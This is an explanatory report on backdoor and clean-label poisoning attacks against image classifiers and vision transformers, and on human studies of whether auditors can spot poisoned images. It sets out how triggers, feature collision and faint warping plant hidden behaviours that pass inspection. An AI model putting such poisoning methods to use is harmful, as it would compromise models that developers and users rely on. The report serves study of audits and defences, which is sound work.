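# Can people detect backdoor and clean-label poisoning attacks on vision transformers?

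## How poisoned training images plant a backdoor in a vision transformer

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of images labelled with their classes. Few organisations create and label all these images themselves. They gather them from the web, contributors and older public collections, so an outsider can add images of their own. Adding images to change how the model behaves is called data poisoning. A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning in which the added images train the model to give an answer chosen by the attacker when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other images.

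In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of such an attack. They trained a traffic-sign detector with a backdoor, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. It was a convolutional network, the dominant type for image recognition at the time. Convolutional networks analyse a picture by combining information from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer (ViT) instead relates all parts of the picture to one another at once, but the same kind of attack works on it.

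Every backdoor attack involves two kinds of image. Poisoned images are in the training set, where an auditor might find them before the model is trained. Triggered images are given to the trained model later. In the road-sign case, both kinds showed the sticker. In some attacks, however, the trigger never appears in the poisoned images, so a person who would immediately spot the sticker on a stop sign could look through the whole training set without seeing it.

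### Who the attacker is

Papers on backdoors assume attackers with very different powers. Gu and his co-authors considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads a finished one, so their attacker runs the training and may change anything in it. For an audit of training data, the relevant attacker is weaker, supplying images but controlling neither the training nor the labelling. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that such an attacker could leave images on the web for a data-collection bot to pick up. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) assumes the same route for ViTs.

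An attacker who doesn't control training may still know a lot about it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows the model's design and training procedure, because most developers use the same standard ones. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) does not make that assumption. Its attacker knew neither the face-recognition model nor the rest of its training data, but still succeeded more than 90% of the time after adding about 50 images to some 600,000. This attacker also chose the labels of those 50 images, as an insider on a data-collection team might. That is possible only if the collector accepts labels along with the images, rather than having reviewers label every image by what it shows.

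Some attackers tamper with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of the data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes altered model files in public repositories and single bits flipped in a device's memory. Inspecting training images does not reliably reveal such tampering, so these attacks fall outside this report's question.

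### From patches to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer (ViT). The model size called ViT-Base can cut a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. One learned matrix, the same for all patches, turns those numbers into a vector, also of length 768 in ViT-Base. The model then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid, and the sum is called a token. In front of the 196 patch tokens the model puts a class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture and starts out the same for every image. The class token collects the information used for the prediction.

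The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. In each layer a step called self-attention moves information between tokens, and a small neural network then processes every token separately. Self-attention came to vision from machine translation, where Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it this form:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which become that token's rows in the tables Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives a 197 by 197 grid of scores, in which the score in row *i* and column *j* controls how much information token *i* takes from token *j*.

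The *d* under the root is the length of a query or key. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance *d*, so longer vectors tend to give larger scores. Dividing by √*d* brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this correction the softmax would have extremely small gradients. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total of the row, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens. Each layer of ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel "heads", each with its own matrices and a *d* of 64, then combines the results and adds them to the token's previous vector.

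Because of the exponential, a single patch can outweigh the rest of the picture. Suppose that, in the class token's row, one patch has a score of 4 after the division and the other 196 tokens have 0. The patch then gets 22% of the weight, compared with about 0.5% if all tokens had equal weight. At a score of 8, it gets 94%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads draw on most of the image even in the lowest layers, so a small square in a corner can affect the class token early and strongly if training has produced queries and keys that match it. Researchers can draw these weights over the picture as an attention map.

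The model uses only the class token from the last transformer layer. A linear layer turns that token's vector into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Developers usually train a ViT on a large collection of images first (14 million or 303 million in the original work), then replace the linear layer and continue training on a smaller set of their own. Poisoned images could enter the training data at either stage.

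### How a few images tie a trigger to a class

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts probabilities for a batch of images, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the given labels, and the training algorithm shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The model can learn to use anything in the pixels that helps predict the label. If an attacker adds a few dozen photographs of dogs, trucks and ships, all with the same small square in one corner and the label "bird", the square is the only visual feature they all share. Their subjects point to other classes, so a change that links the square to "bird" lowers the loss on all of them. Images that the model gets wrong also tend to produce larger weight changes, which gives a small group of poisoned images more influence than its size suggests.

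When poisoned images are correctly labelled, a model can learn to classify them without using the trigger. Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, and the attack mostly failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class, the success rate passed 50% for only one class out of ten. The model learned the trigger once they also altered the images slightly, so that they were hard for the model to classify by content but a person would still accept the label. During training, the loss on these poisoned images was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower, but it stayed high on the same images with the trigger removed. This is good evidence that the model was classifying them by the trigger.

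That experiment used a convolutional network and small images. Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues tested transformers in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, an extended version of the 2022 study. They added 600 poisoned images to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained only the final layer of a ViT-Base on the result. The model later put 69.6% of triggered images into the attacker's class when the poisoned images showed the trigger and carried wrong labels, and 61.4% when they carried correct labels and did not show the trigger. Both figures are averages over ten pairs of classes. According to the 2022 version, models trained on clean data never made this error.

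A developer who tests a poisoned model on held-out images will see almost no sign of the backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger and so never activate the planted rule. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), a model with enough capacity learns both the ordinary relationship between images and labels and the planted one. The clean ViT-Base classified 79.05% of the test images correctly, and the two poisoned models classified 78.79% and 79.04% correctly. With a third attack, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, accuracy was 80.78%, higher than for the clean model. The developer also has no clean version of the model to compare with.

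Gu and colleagues could see the backdoor in their traffic-sign network only by examining its internal activations. The network's accuracy on clean signs was close to normal, but groups of units in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. Poisoning too many images can expose an attack, however. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the model relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified that entire class whenever the trigger was missing.

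### Poison rate and attack success rate

The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, so 50 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 make a rate of 0.1%. The 600 images in the ImageNet experiment come to about 0.05%. Some papers divide by the size of the target class instead. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, 75 poisoned images are 0.15% of the training set but 1.5% of the target class.

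The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them birds, and the attacker's class is "bird". The tester puts the trigger on the 9,000 pictures that show something else. If the model classifies 7,200 of them as birds, the attack success rate is 80%. Turner and colleagues leave out the real birds in this way because a model without a backdoor would classify most of them correctly, and counting them would give it a success rate close to 10%. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues print does not exclude pictures already in the attacker's class. In the ImageNet experiment, the test covered only pictures from one source class at a time, which is a narrower task than making the model misclassify pictures from every class. Success rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

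### Three attacks, and what a person would see

In a **dirty-label backdoor** attack, the poisoned images carry wrong labels. For example, a picture of a dog with a small square in the corner might be labelled "bird". *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes such images as often easy to identify because of the wrong label and the visible trigger. The trigger can also be faint or invisible, as with the warped pictures, which leaves only the label as a clue. A wrong label alone is weak evidence of an attack, since honest datasets contain mistakes too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, tested their models against both ImageNet's original labels and a cleaned-up set. Still, an auditor who corrects or deletes every mislabelled image stops the attack, even without recognising it.

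A **clean-label backdoor** also depends on a trigger, but every poisoned image has a label that a person would call correct. In the version by Turner and his co-authors, the training images contain the trigger, so the auditor would see a bird labelled "bird", perhaps with a faint pattern at the corners and a slightly odd texture. The researchers judged that the labels still looked right from their own inspection of images.

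Other clean-label backdoors use hidden-trigger poisons, which leave the trigger pattern out of the training images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) does this through feature collision, in which a poisoned image looks like the target class but the model's internal features for it resemble those of a triggered image from another class. An auditor would see an iPod labelled "iPod", with slight distortion at most. The trigger appears only when the attacker uses it on the trained model, and it can then be a plainly visible patch.

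The third attack is **clean-label poisoning of one particular image**, and it has no trigger. The attacker picks a single picture that the model will meet later, such as a photograph of a fish, and adds correctly labelled images of dogs to the training set that cause the model to classify that photograph as a dog. The attacker doesn't alter the photograph. Shafahi and colleagues, who named their attacks "clean-label", did this with one poisoned image in a training set of about 1,800 and succeeded in all 1,099 attempts, each with a different target. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. They acknowledged that the conditions were unusually favourable, because they trained only the last layer and it had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they trained every layer, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

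Shafahi and his co-authors also wrote of the target image gaining a "backdoor" into the wrong class, which helps to explain why people confuse this attack with the previous one. In both cases, an auditor sees ordinary training pictures with correct labels. After training, a backdoor works on any number of pictures that carry the trigger, so a defender can look for a pattern that keeps changing the model's answers. This attack has no such pattern and makes the model get only one photograph wrong. The success rate that Shafahi and his co-authors report is therefore a share of attempts, not of triggered images.

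## 2017 to 2020: from mislabelled images to correctly labelled ones

In 2017, Gu and colleagues poisoned pictures of stop signs in a way that a reviewer could have noticed from both the image and the label. Each picture showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and each was labelled "speed limit". In their scenario, however, nobody would have checked the pictures, because the attacker ran the training and the customer could only measure the finished network's accuracy. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% with the square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned pictures. The poisoned networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The largest change in accuracy for any class of clean signs was with the bomb trigger, where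 accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

A trigger could also be much smaller. Gu and his co-authors tested a single bright pixel in the corner of images of handwritten digits, and the network assigned the attacker's chosen label to more than 99.9% of the images that had it. A person could easily overlook one pixel, but a short program would find it at once because that corner was dark in every clean image.

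Researchers then turned to attackers who only supply images. A reviewer may see those images before training starts and notice a wrong label or a visible trigger. Work published from 2018 to 2020 showed that an attacker needs neither.

### How a wrong label gives an attack away

Turner and colleagues argued that a person would notice mislabelled poisons, and they tested this with a simple screening method. They put 100 poisoned images into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean. They used this classifier to calculate the loss for every training image, which is high when the given label doesn't fit the classifier's prediction. They then looked at the 300 images with the highest loss and found about 20 of the poisoned ones, all clearly mislabelled. A random selection of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

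This is good evidence that wrong labels attract attention, but a reviewer who deleted only the 20 would probably have left a working attack in place. About 80 poisoned images were further down the list, and in another experiment on the same dataset, about 75 were enough for a very effective backdoor. The 20 would be more useful as a warning, because they all have the same corner pattern and a search for it could find the rest. The reviewers in this test were the researchers themselves, who knew what a poisoned image looked like.

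### Why a model can ignore a trigger on a correctly labelled image

Putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class mostly failed, as the previous section described, because of how the loss works. A common loss function is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label. A training step then raises the score of the labelled class in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose a dog with a square in the corner has the label "bird", and the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.01. Then 1 − *p* is 0.99, and the square is one of the few things in the picture that the model can use to predict "bird". If the picture shows a real bird, the model may already give "bird" a probability of 0.95 because of the beak and feathers. Then 1 − *p* is only 0.05, about a twentieth as large, so the training step does little to make the model use the square.

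Turner and colleagues overcame this by making the picture harder to classify. In one version, they used an image generator to blend in a trace of another class. In the other, they made small pixel changes that misled a separate model. The pixel changes worked better. The researchers suggested that a blended picture tends to be blurred and to lack clear features of any class, so the model can fit it with only a weak link between the trigger and the label, and that link then fails on a sharp photograph. Pixel changes can add features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them. In an experiment with random noise, a little noise strengthened the attack but a lot weakened it, which fits this explanation.

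Stronger alterations made the attack more successful but reduced image quality and made the labels less plausible, so the researchers had to keep the alterations small. In their test with dogs as the target class, the attack also needed more poisoned images when the trigger was less visible: 75 no longer worked, but 300 did.

An attacker can put a faint trigger in the training images and use a stronger version of it on the trained model. Wherever the faint trigger had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger raised the success rate to nearly 100%. An auditor who finds only a slight irregularity in the training images therefore can't assume its effect would be slight.

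Recent work still supports the point about correct labels. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a newer attack, describes the same competition between the trigger and the ordinary features of the class, but reports that overcoming it no longer takes heavy computation. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) also describes models relying on the trigger when an image is hard to classify. *HalluProbe* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors in vision-language models, describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones but harder to notice.

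### Two different pictures with the same features

Feature collision, which lets an attacker leave the trigger out of the training set, depends on how a classifier's layers divide the work. The layers before the last one turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer receives only this list and draws a boundary between the classes. If two pictures have almost the same features, the last layer treats them almost identically, even if one shows a dog and the other a fish.

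Researchers had already found that such pairs exist. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes earlier work by Sabour and colleagues, who altered a picture so that it looked unchanged but produced the internal activations of a different picture. They used this to mislead a finished network. Shafahi and colleagues applied the idea to training data, and *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* then combined it with a trigger. Subramanya and colleagues give the aim of the hidden-trigger version as:

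$$\arg\min_{z}\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-t\|_\infty<\epsilon$$

Take an attacker who wants a model to classify mountain bikes as iPods. The terms then have the following meanings:

- *t* is an ordinary picture from the target class, here an iPod.
- *s* is a picture from the source class, a mountain bike, and *s̃* is the same picture with the trigger pasted on it.
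- *z* is the poisoned image that the attacker is looking for.
- *f* is the part of the network that turns a picture into features.
- ‖*f*(*z*) − *f*(*s̃*)‖₂² measures how far apart the features of *z* and *s̃* are. It takes the difference in each feature, squares it and adds up the results.
- ‖*z* − *t*‖∞ is the largest difference between *z* and *t* in any single colour value, and *ε* is the limit on that difference.

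The "arg min" means that the attacker is looking for the *z* with the smallest feature distance among all pictures within the limit. Because *z* is labelled "iPod", the model learns to put *z*'s features on the iPod side of the boundary. A bike with the trigger has similar features, so it may end up there too. The picture *s̃*, which contains the trigger, never enters the training set.

In the attack by Shafahi and his co-authors, the one photograph the attacker wants misclassified takes the place of *s̃*. They penalised visible differences instead of setting a fixed limit, but the attack on the dog-and-fish classifier also succeeded every time when they allowed no colour value to change by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training on the poisoned picture rotated the last layer's boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training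 data.

The attack failed when Shafahi and his co-authors trained every layer of a smaller network. The early layers changed until a poisoned frog, whose features had matched those of an airplane, was among the other frogs again. The boundary hardly moved, and the airplane kept its correct class. The poisoned picture had exploited a flaw in the early layers, and training on that picture corrected the flaw. A later attack succeeded with about 50 pictures, but it also blended a faint copy of the target photograph into each one, so there was again something for an auditor to see. Shafahi and his co-authors thought that an auditor who didn't know the target photograph, and didn't see the poisoned pictures side by side, would be unlikely to flag them, but they didn't test this on auditors.

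When only the last layer was trainable, hiding the trigger made little difference to the attack's success rate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* compared its method with BadNets-style poisons, which have visible triggers and wrong labels, on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, using a separate two-class model for each pair. With 100 poisoned images, the models misclassified about 56% of triggered pictures after the hidden-trigger attack and 58% after the BadNets-style attack. With 400, the figures were about 79% and 78%. Training more of the network weakened the hidden-trigger attack in this paper too. In a separate comparison, its success rate was about 50% when only the last layer was trained and 35% when the last three were.

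*Sleeper Agent* later reported that this method fails on networks trained from scratch, and presented one that works on them. The original method is still relevant to vision transformers because it worked when Subramanya and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ViT-Base.

### How small pixel changes add up

Changes too small to see can give a photograph of an iPod the features of a mountain bike. A simplified example shows how. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 255. The example uses a single feature, calculated by multiplying each value by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results.

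Raising each value with a positive weight by 2 and lowering each value with a negative weight by 2 moves the feature by 150,528 × 0.002, or about 301, because each change moves it by 0.002 in the same direction. If the changes of 2 went up and down at random, most would cancel out and the feature would typically move by less than 1. Replacing one patch of 16 by 16 pixels alters 768 values. Even if each changed by the full 255 in the most effective direction, the feature would move by 768 × 0.255, or about 196. A person would see that patch immediately, but it moves the feature less than the invisible change spread over the whole picture.

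Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalised this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If *n* input values each change by *ε* in the most effective direction, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the weighted sum changes by *εmn*. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if *ε* stays the same. They tested this on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the altered digits.

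Deep networks are more complicated than one weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that their response is far from linear even very close to a given picture, especially in the directions that mislead them, which contradicts the explanation by Goodfellow and his co-authors. Feature collision also has to match many features at once, 2,048 of them in the dog-and-fish experiment. The weighted-sum example therefore doesn't fully explain why the attack works on a deep network, but it does show why the size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to the size of the change in features.

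### Which checks fail and which remain

In the iPod example, the evidence of tampering is that the picture's features are unusually close to those of a mountain bike with the trigger. Relabelling the whole training set would give the poisoned picture the same label again, and deleting every mislabelled picture would remove only accidental errors and attacks that use wrong labels. Searching for a patch would also fail, because the training set doesn't contain one. Label-consistent poisons do contain a pattern, so a search for repeated marks might find them if the marks aren't too faint. *HalluProbe* also describes screening for inconsistent labels as less effective against clean-label poisons, so the 2019 conclusion about label checks still holds.

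*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* describes its poisoned images as "almost impossible to detect by manual inspection", but that was the researchers' own impression. Later tests on people support it. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), for example, 20 people who tried to pick the one poisoned picture out of five were wrong nearly 80% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

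Checking labels is still worthwhile, since an attacker may use a simple method. Abbasi and colleagues describe cleaning the dataset and filtering by a model's internal activations as effective against many mislabelled and patch-based poisons. Parts of the older checks may also work on correctly labelled images. Turner and colleagues tried a screening method in which a classifier ranked the pictures and a person then looked at the top of the list. Their label-consistent pictures are hard for other models to classify, so they might still rank highly. But the person would see a bird labelled "bird" and move on, so the human step would fail even though the ranking had worked.

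Examining the features does not always reveal the poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* tested a defence called spectral signatures, which uses statistics to flag pictures whose features stand apart from the rest of their class. The researchers applied it directly to the class they had poisoned, where 100 of the 900 pictures were poisoned, and set it to flag 135. Across ten pairs of classes, it caught no poisoned pictures in eight pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 15 each time, so in most cases the poisoned pictures stood out less than the ordinary ones. The researchers attributed this to a lack of clear separation between the features of the two groups.

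A different kind of check compares each picture's label with the labels of the pictures that have the most similar features. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Deep k-NN, as a strong defence against clean-label attacks. A picture of a dog that had been poisoned to have the features of a fish would have mostly fish as neighbours, so the label "dog" would look wrong even though it fits the picture. The check should work particularly well against the attack by Shafahi and his co-authors. It is less clear whether it would catch hidden-trigger poisons, because the triggered pictures they resemble are not in the training set and so can't appear among their neighbours.

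Han and colleagues' own method finds poisons by their similarity to a small set of pictures that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of feature collision and two later attacks without triggers, and it discarded less than 2% of the training data. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. The 2018 form of feature collision is therefore far easier to detect than one would expect from looking at the pictures, at least on this dataset of small images. But the method needs some confirmed poisons for comparison, and Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this general kind. Someone would have to identify the first examples through slower forensic work or after an attack had come to light.

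## 2021 and 2022: the first tests of whether people notice

Until 2020, claims that people would overlook a poisoned image rested mainly on the researchers' own impressions. In 2021, researchers presenting new attacks began to test these claims on other people. *LIRA* (2021) reports one such test. Nguyen and Tran (2021) ran another in *WaNet*, and later papers copied its design.

The WaNet trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the whole picture, like a print on rubber that has been stretched a little in places. Nguyen and Tran argued that people are good at spotting things that don't belong, such as a patch or stripes, but bad at noticing small changes of shape. The attacker applies the same warping to the poisoned training images and to the triggered images shown to the finished model, so a test of how visible it is applies to both.

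### Fifty traffic signs and forty viewers

Nguyen and Tran picked 25 random images from a collection of German traffic-sign photographs and made a warped copy of each. They mixed the copies with the originals and asked 40 people to judge whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers. They repeated the test with four older triggers. Before each test, they taught the viewers how the attack works and what its images look like.

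Researchers usually report the result of such a test as a fooling rate, the share of judgements that are wrong. For WaNet, it was 28.0% overall, 38.6% for warped pictures and 17.4% for clean ones. For the older triggers, the overall rate was between 2.6% and 7.7%. Nguyen and Tran called their trigger imperceptible and described 38.6% as not far from the 50% expected from random answers.

Their figures show that warping is much harder to notice than the older triggers, but they don't show that it is imperceptible. On average, a viewer found about 15 of the 25 warped signs and wrongly marked about 4 of the 25 clean ones. Of the two warped signs that viewers caught most often, one was a circular sign that was not quite round, and the other had a slightly curved right edge.

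Knowing what shape a traffic sign should be probably helped the viewers. They might miss more warped pictures of animals such as dogs, whose outlines are less regular. The viewers also had the original of every warped sign somewhere among the 50 pictures, and they knew which kind of change to look for. An auditor would usually have neither advantage, and poisoned images would make up far less than half of the set. However, the networks in the study processed these signs at only 32 by 32 pixels. If the viewers saw them at that size too, slight distortions would have been harder to see than in a larger photograph.

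### Hits, false alarms and d′

A fooling rate for altered pictures means little without knowing how often people call clean ones genuine. If people can't tell the two apart, their fooling rate depends only on how readily they answer "altered". It is 100% for someone who calls every picture genuine and zero for someone who calls every picture altered.

Comparing 38.6% with 50% does not account for this. The WaNet viewers marked 39.4% of all pictures as altered. If they had marked the same number at random, they would have missed 60.6% of the warped pictures, so it is fairer to compare 38.6% with 60.6%. The overall error rate of 28.0% can be compared with 50%, because half of the pictures were altered and anyone who ignored the pictures would be wrong about half the time.

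Researchers who study perception separate the ability to see a difference from the readiness to report one. They start from two rates:

- The **hit rate** is the share of altered pictures that viewers call altered. For WaNet it is 100 − 38.6 = 61.4%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of clean pictures that viewers call altered. For WaNet it is 17.4%. Nguyen and Tran's table gives this figure directly, and it fits the overall rate, since the average of 38.6 and 17.4 is 28.0.

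The sensitivity index, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", combines the two:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The underlying assumption is that every picture looks suspicious to the viewer to some degree. The degrees of suspicion form a bell curve for clean pictures and another of the same width for altered ones. The viewer answers "altered" whenever the suspicion passes some threshold. The index *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If the curves coincide, *d′* is 0 and the viewer is guessing. A more cautious viewer has a higher threshold, which lowers both rates but leaves *d′* the same.

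The function *z* converts a rate into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the curve's area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For WaNet, *z*(0.614) is 0.29 and *z*(0.174) is −0.94, so *d′* is 0.29 + 0.94 = 1.23. A viewer with this sensitivity who saw one clean and one warped picture, and had to choose the warped one, would be right about 81% of the time. The trained viewers could therefore tell the pictures apart, although they made many mistakes.

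The 1.23 is a figure for the whole group, so it could come from 40 similar viewers or from a mix of sharp-eyed and careless ones, and an organisation choosing auditors would want to know which.

### A trigger that viewers could not see

*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) used the same design, with 25 traffic signs, an altered copy of each, and 40 people who had learned about the attacks beforehand. Its trigger slightly reduces the number of distinct colours in a picture, a change human eyes are not very sensitive to. The viewers missed 50.7% of the altered pictures and marked 48.1% of the clean ones as altered. The hit rate of 49.3% was almost the same as the false-alarm rate, so *d′* was about 0.03.

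The two rates differed by 1.2 percentage points. With about 1,000 answers of each kind, chance alone would often produce a gap of two points, so the test gives no evidence that viewers could see the trigger. It can't rule out a slight ability to see it, especially since it used only 25 signs.

Wang and colleagues also retested the older triggers. The table shows the results of both studies, with *d′* calculated from their published rates. "Missed" is the share of altered pictures that viewers called genuine.

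| Trigger | 2021: missed | 2021: false alarms | 2021: *d′* | 2022: missed | 2022: false alarms | 2022: *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 3.3 |
| Pattern blended into the picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 | 2.3% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Wavy stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.9 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.0 |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.1 | 5.2% | 14.5% | 2.7 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 | 42.0% | 21.8% | 1.0 |
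| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | – | – | – | 50.7% | 48.1% | 0.03 |

In both studies, viewers recognised the four older triggers easily and the warping with difficulty. Reflections led to many false alarms, perhaps because real photographs of signs contain glare too. Viewers in the first study missed 8.7% of the patches, so some of the errors in these tests probably come from lapses of attention. An auditor looking through thousands of pictures would have such lapses too.

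Wang and colleagues report an overall fooling rate of 30.9% for WaNet, but the average of 42.0% and 21.8% is 31.9%. Their claim that BppAttack does 1.60 times better against human inspection matches the lower figure, and the corrected figure gives a ratio of 1.55. The drop in *d′* from about 1 to almost 0 is more informative than either ratio because it shows that viewers went from some ability to detect the attack to no measurable ability.

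Both papers assume that the attacker runs the training rather than only supplying images. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training has difficulty learning such a small change, so they changed the training method. Nguyen and Tran could plant their backdoor with ordinary training, but the network learned tiny pixel-level traces left by the warping instead of the warping itself, and an existing defence detected the backdoor. The tests show that people can fail to see a trigger that a network can learn, but they don't show that an attacker who only supplies images could use one as faint as BppAttack's.

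### Scores in place of viewers

Tests on people take time, so many papers instead use formulas that compare an altered picture with its original. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the three most common ones.

The **peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR)** depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes over all colour values. For values from 0 to 255, it is:

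$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \cdot \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher score means a smaller change. If every colour value changes by 2, the MSE is 4 and the PSNR is about 42 dB. PSNR doesn't measure where a change is or what it looks like. If a square covers 0.9% of the picture and changes each value inside it by 127, the MSE is 0.009 × 127², or about 145, and the PSNR is 26.5 dB. Changing every value in the picture by about 12 would give the same score, though it might only make the picture look slightly brighter.

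The **structural similarity index (SSIM)** compares small areas of the two pictures in brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark. The SSIM of an area is the product of the three results, each raised to a power that sets how much it counts. Identical areas score 1. The score for a whole picture is usually the average over all areas. If a square covers 1% of a picture and the areas there score only 0.2, while the rest is unchanged, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992. The score is close to 1 even though anyone would see the square.

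**Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS)** runs both images through a pretrained network and compares their features at several layers. It squares and weights the differences, averages them over all positions in each layer, and sums the results across layers. A lower score means the images are more alike. Because of this averaging, a small patch can again have little effect on the score. LPIPS might also fail in the opposite direction, since a feature-collision poison could get a high score and still look normal.

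*Poison Ink* (2021) reports all three scores alongside a test on people. Thirty volunteers familiar with backdoor attacks saw a clean picture beside its altered version and had to choose the clean one. On ImageNet photographs, a visible patch had an SSIM of 0.9921 and fooled nobody. The paper's own trigger had a slightly worse SSIM, 0.9915, but viewers chose wrongly 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another trigger, which leaves a faint checkerboard in smooth areas, had a lower SSIM than the patch, 0.9665, but still fooled viewers 38% of the time. On this evidence, SSIM is of little use for comparing a patch with a change spread over the whole picture.

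These fooling rates may be less precise than they look. *Poison Ink* describes 1,500 answers for each attack, but every rate it prints is a multiple of 1/60, which is unlikely with that many answers. If each rate comes from only 60 answers, the 53% could easily have been 45% or 60%, though the contrast with the patch would still be clear.

The checkerboard was much harder to see than WaNet's warped signs, although their fooling rates are nearly identical, at 38% and 38.6%. Viewers in the checkerboard test compared two pictures side by side, and in such a test *d′* is √2 times the *z* of the share they get right. They were right 62% of the time, so *d′* is about 0.4, compared with 1.2 for WaNet. Fooling rates are also hard to compare when chance levels differ. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* cites WaNet as the model for its one-in-five test, but guessing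 in that test gives a fooling rate of 80% instead of 50%.

In *Poison Ink*, PSNR was a better guide than SSIM to what people noticed. Of the seven triggers tested on ImageNet, only the three with a PSNR above 38 fooled anyone. Those three also had the best LPIPS scores. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, however, the patch had a better LPIPS score than WaNet's warping (0.0009 against 0.0042, where lower means less noticeable) and a slightly better SSIM score. People found the patch easier to notice than the warping in the traffic-sign tests, though those used different pictures.

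### Measuring the picture piece by piece

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, measured how much averaging similarity scores can hide local changes. They calculated PSNR and SSIM in windows of 28 by 28 pixels, moved across each video frame. A white-square trigger covering about 0.9% of the frame had an average SSIM of 0.987, higher than the 0.983 of their own trigger, which makes very small changes throughout the video. In the worst window, the white square's SSIM was only 0.173, while their own trigger's was 0.972.

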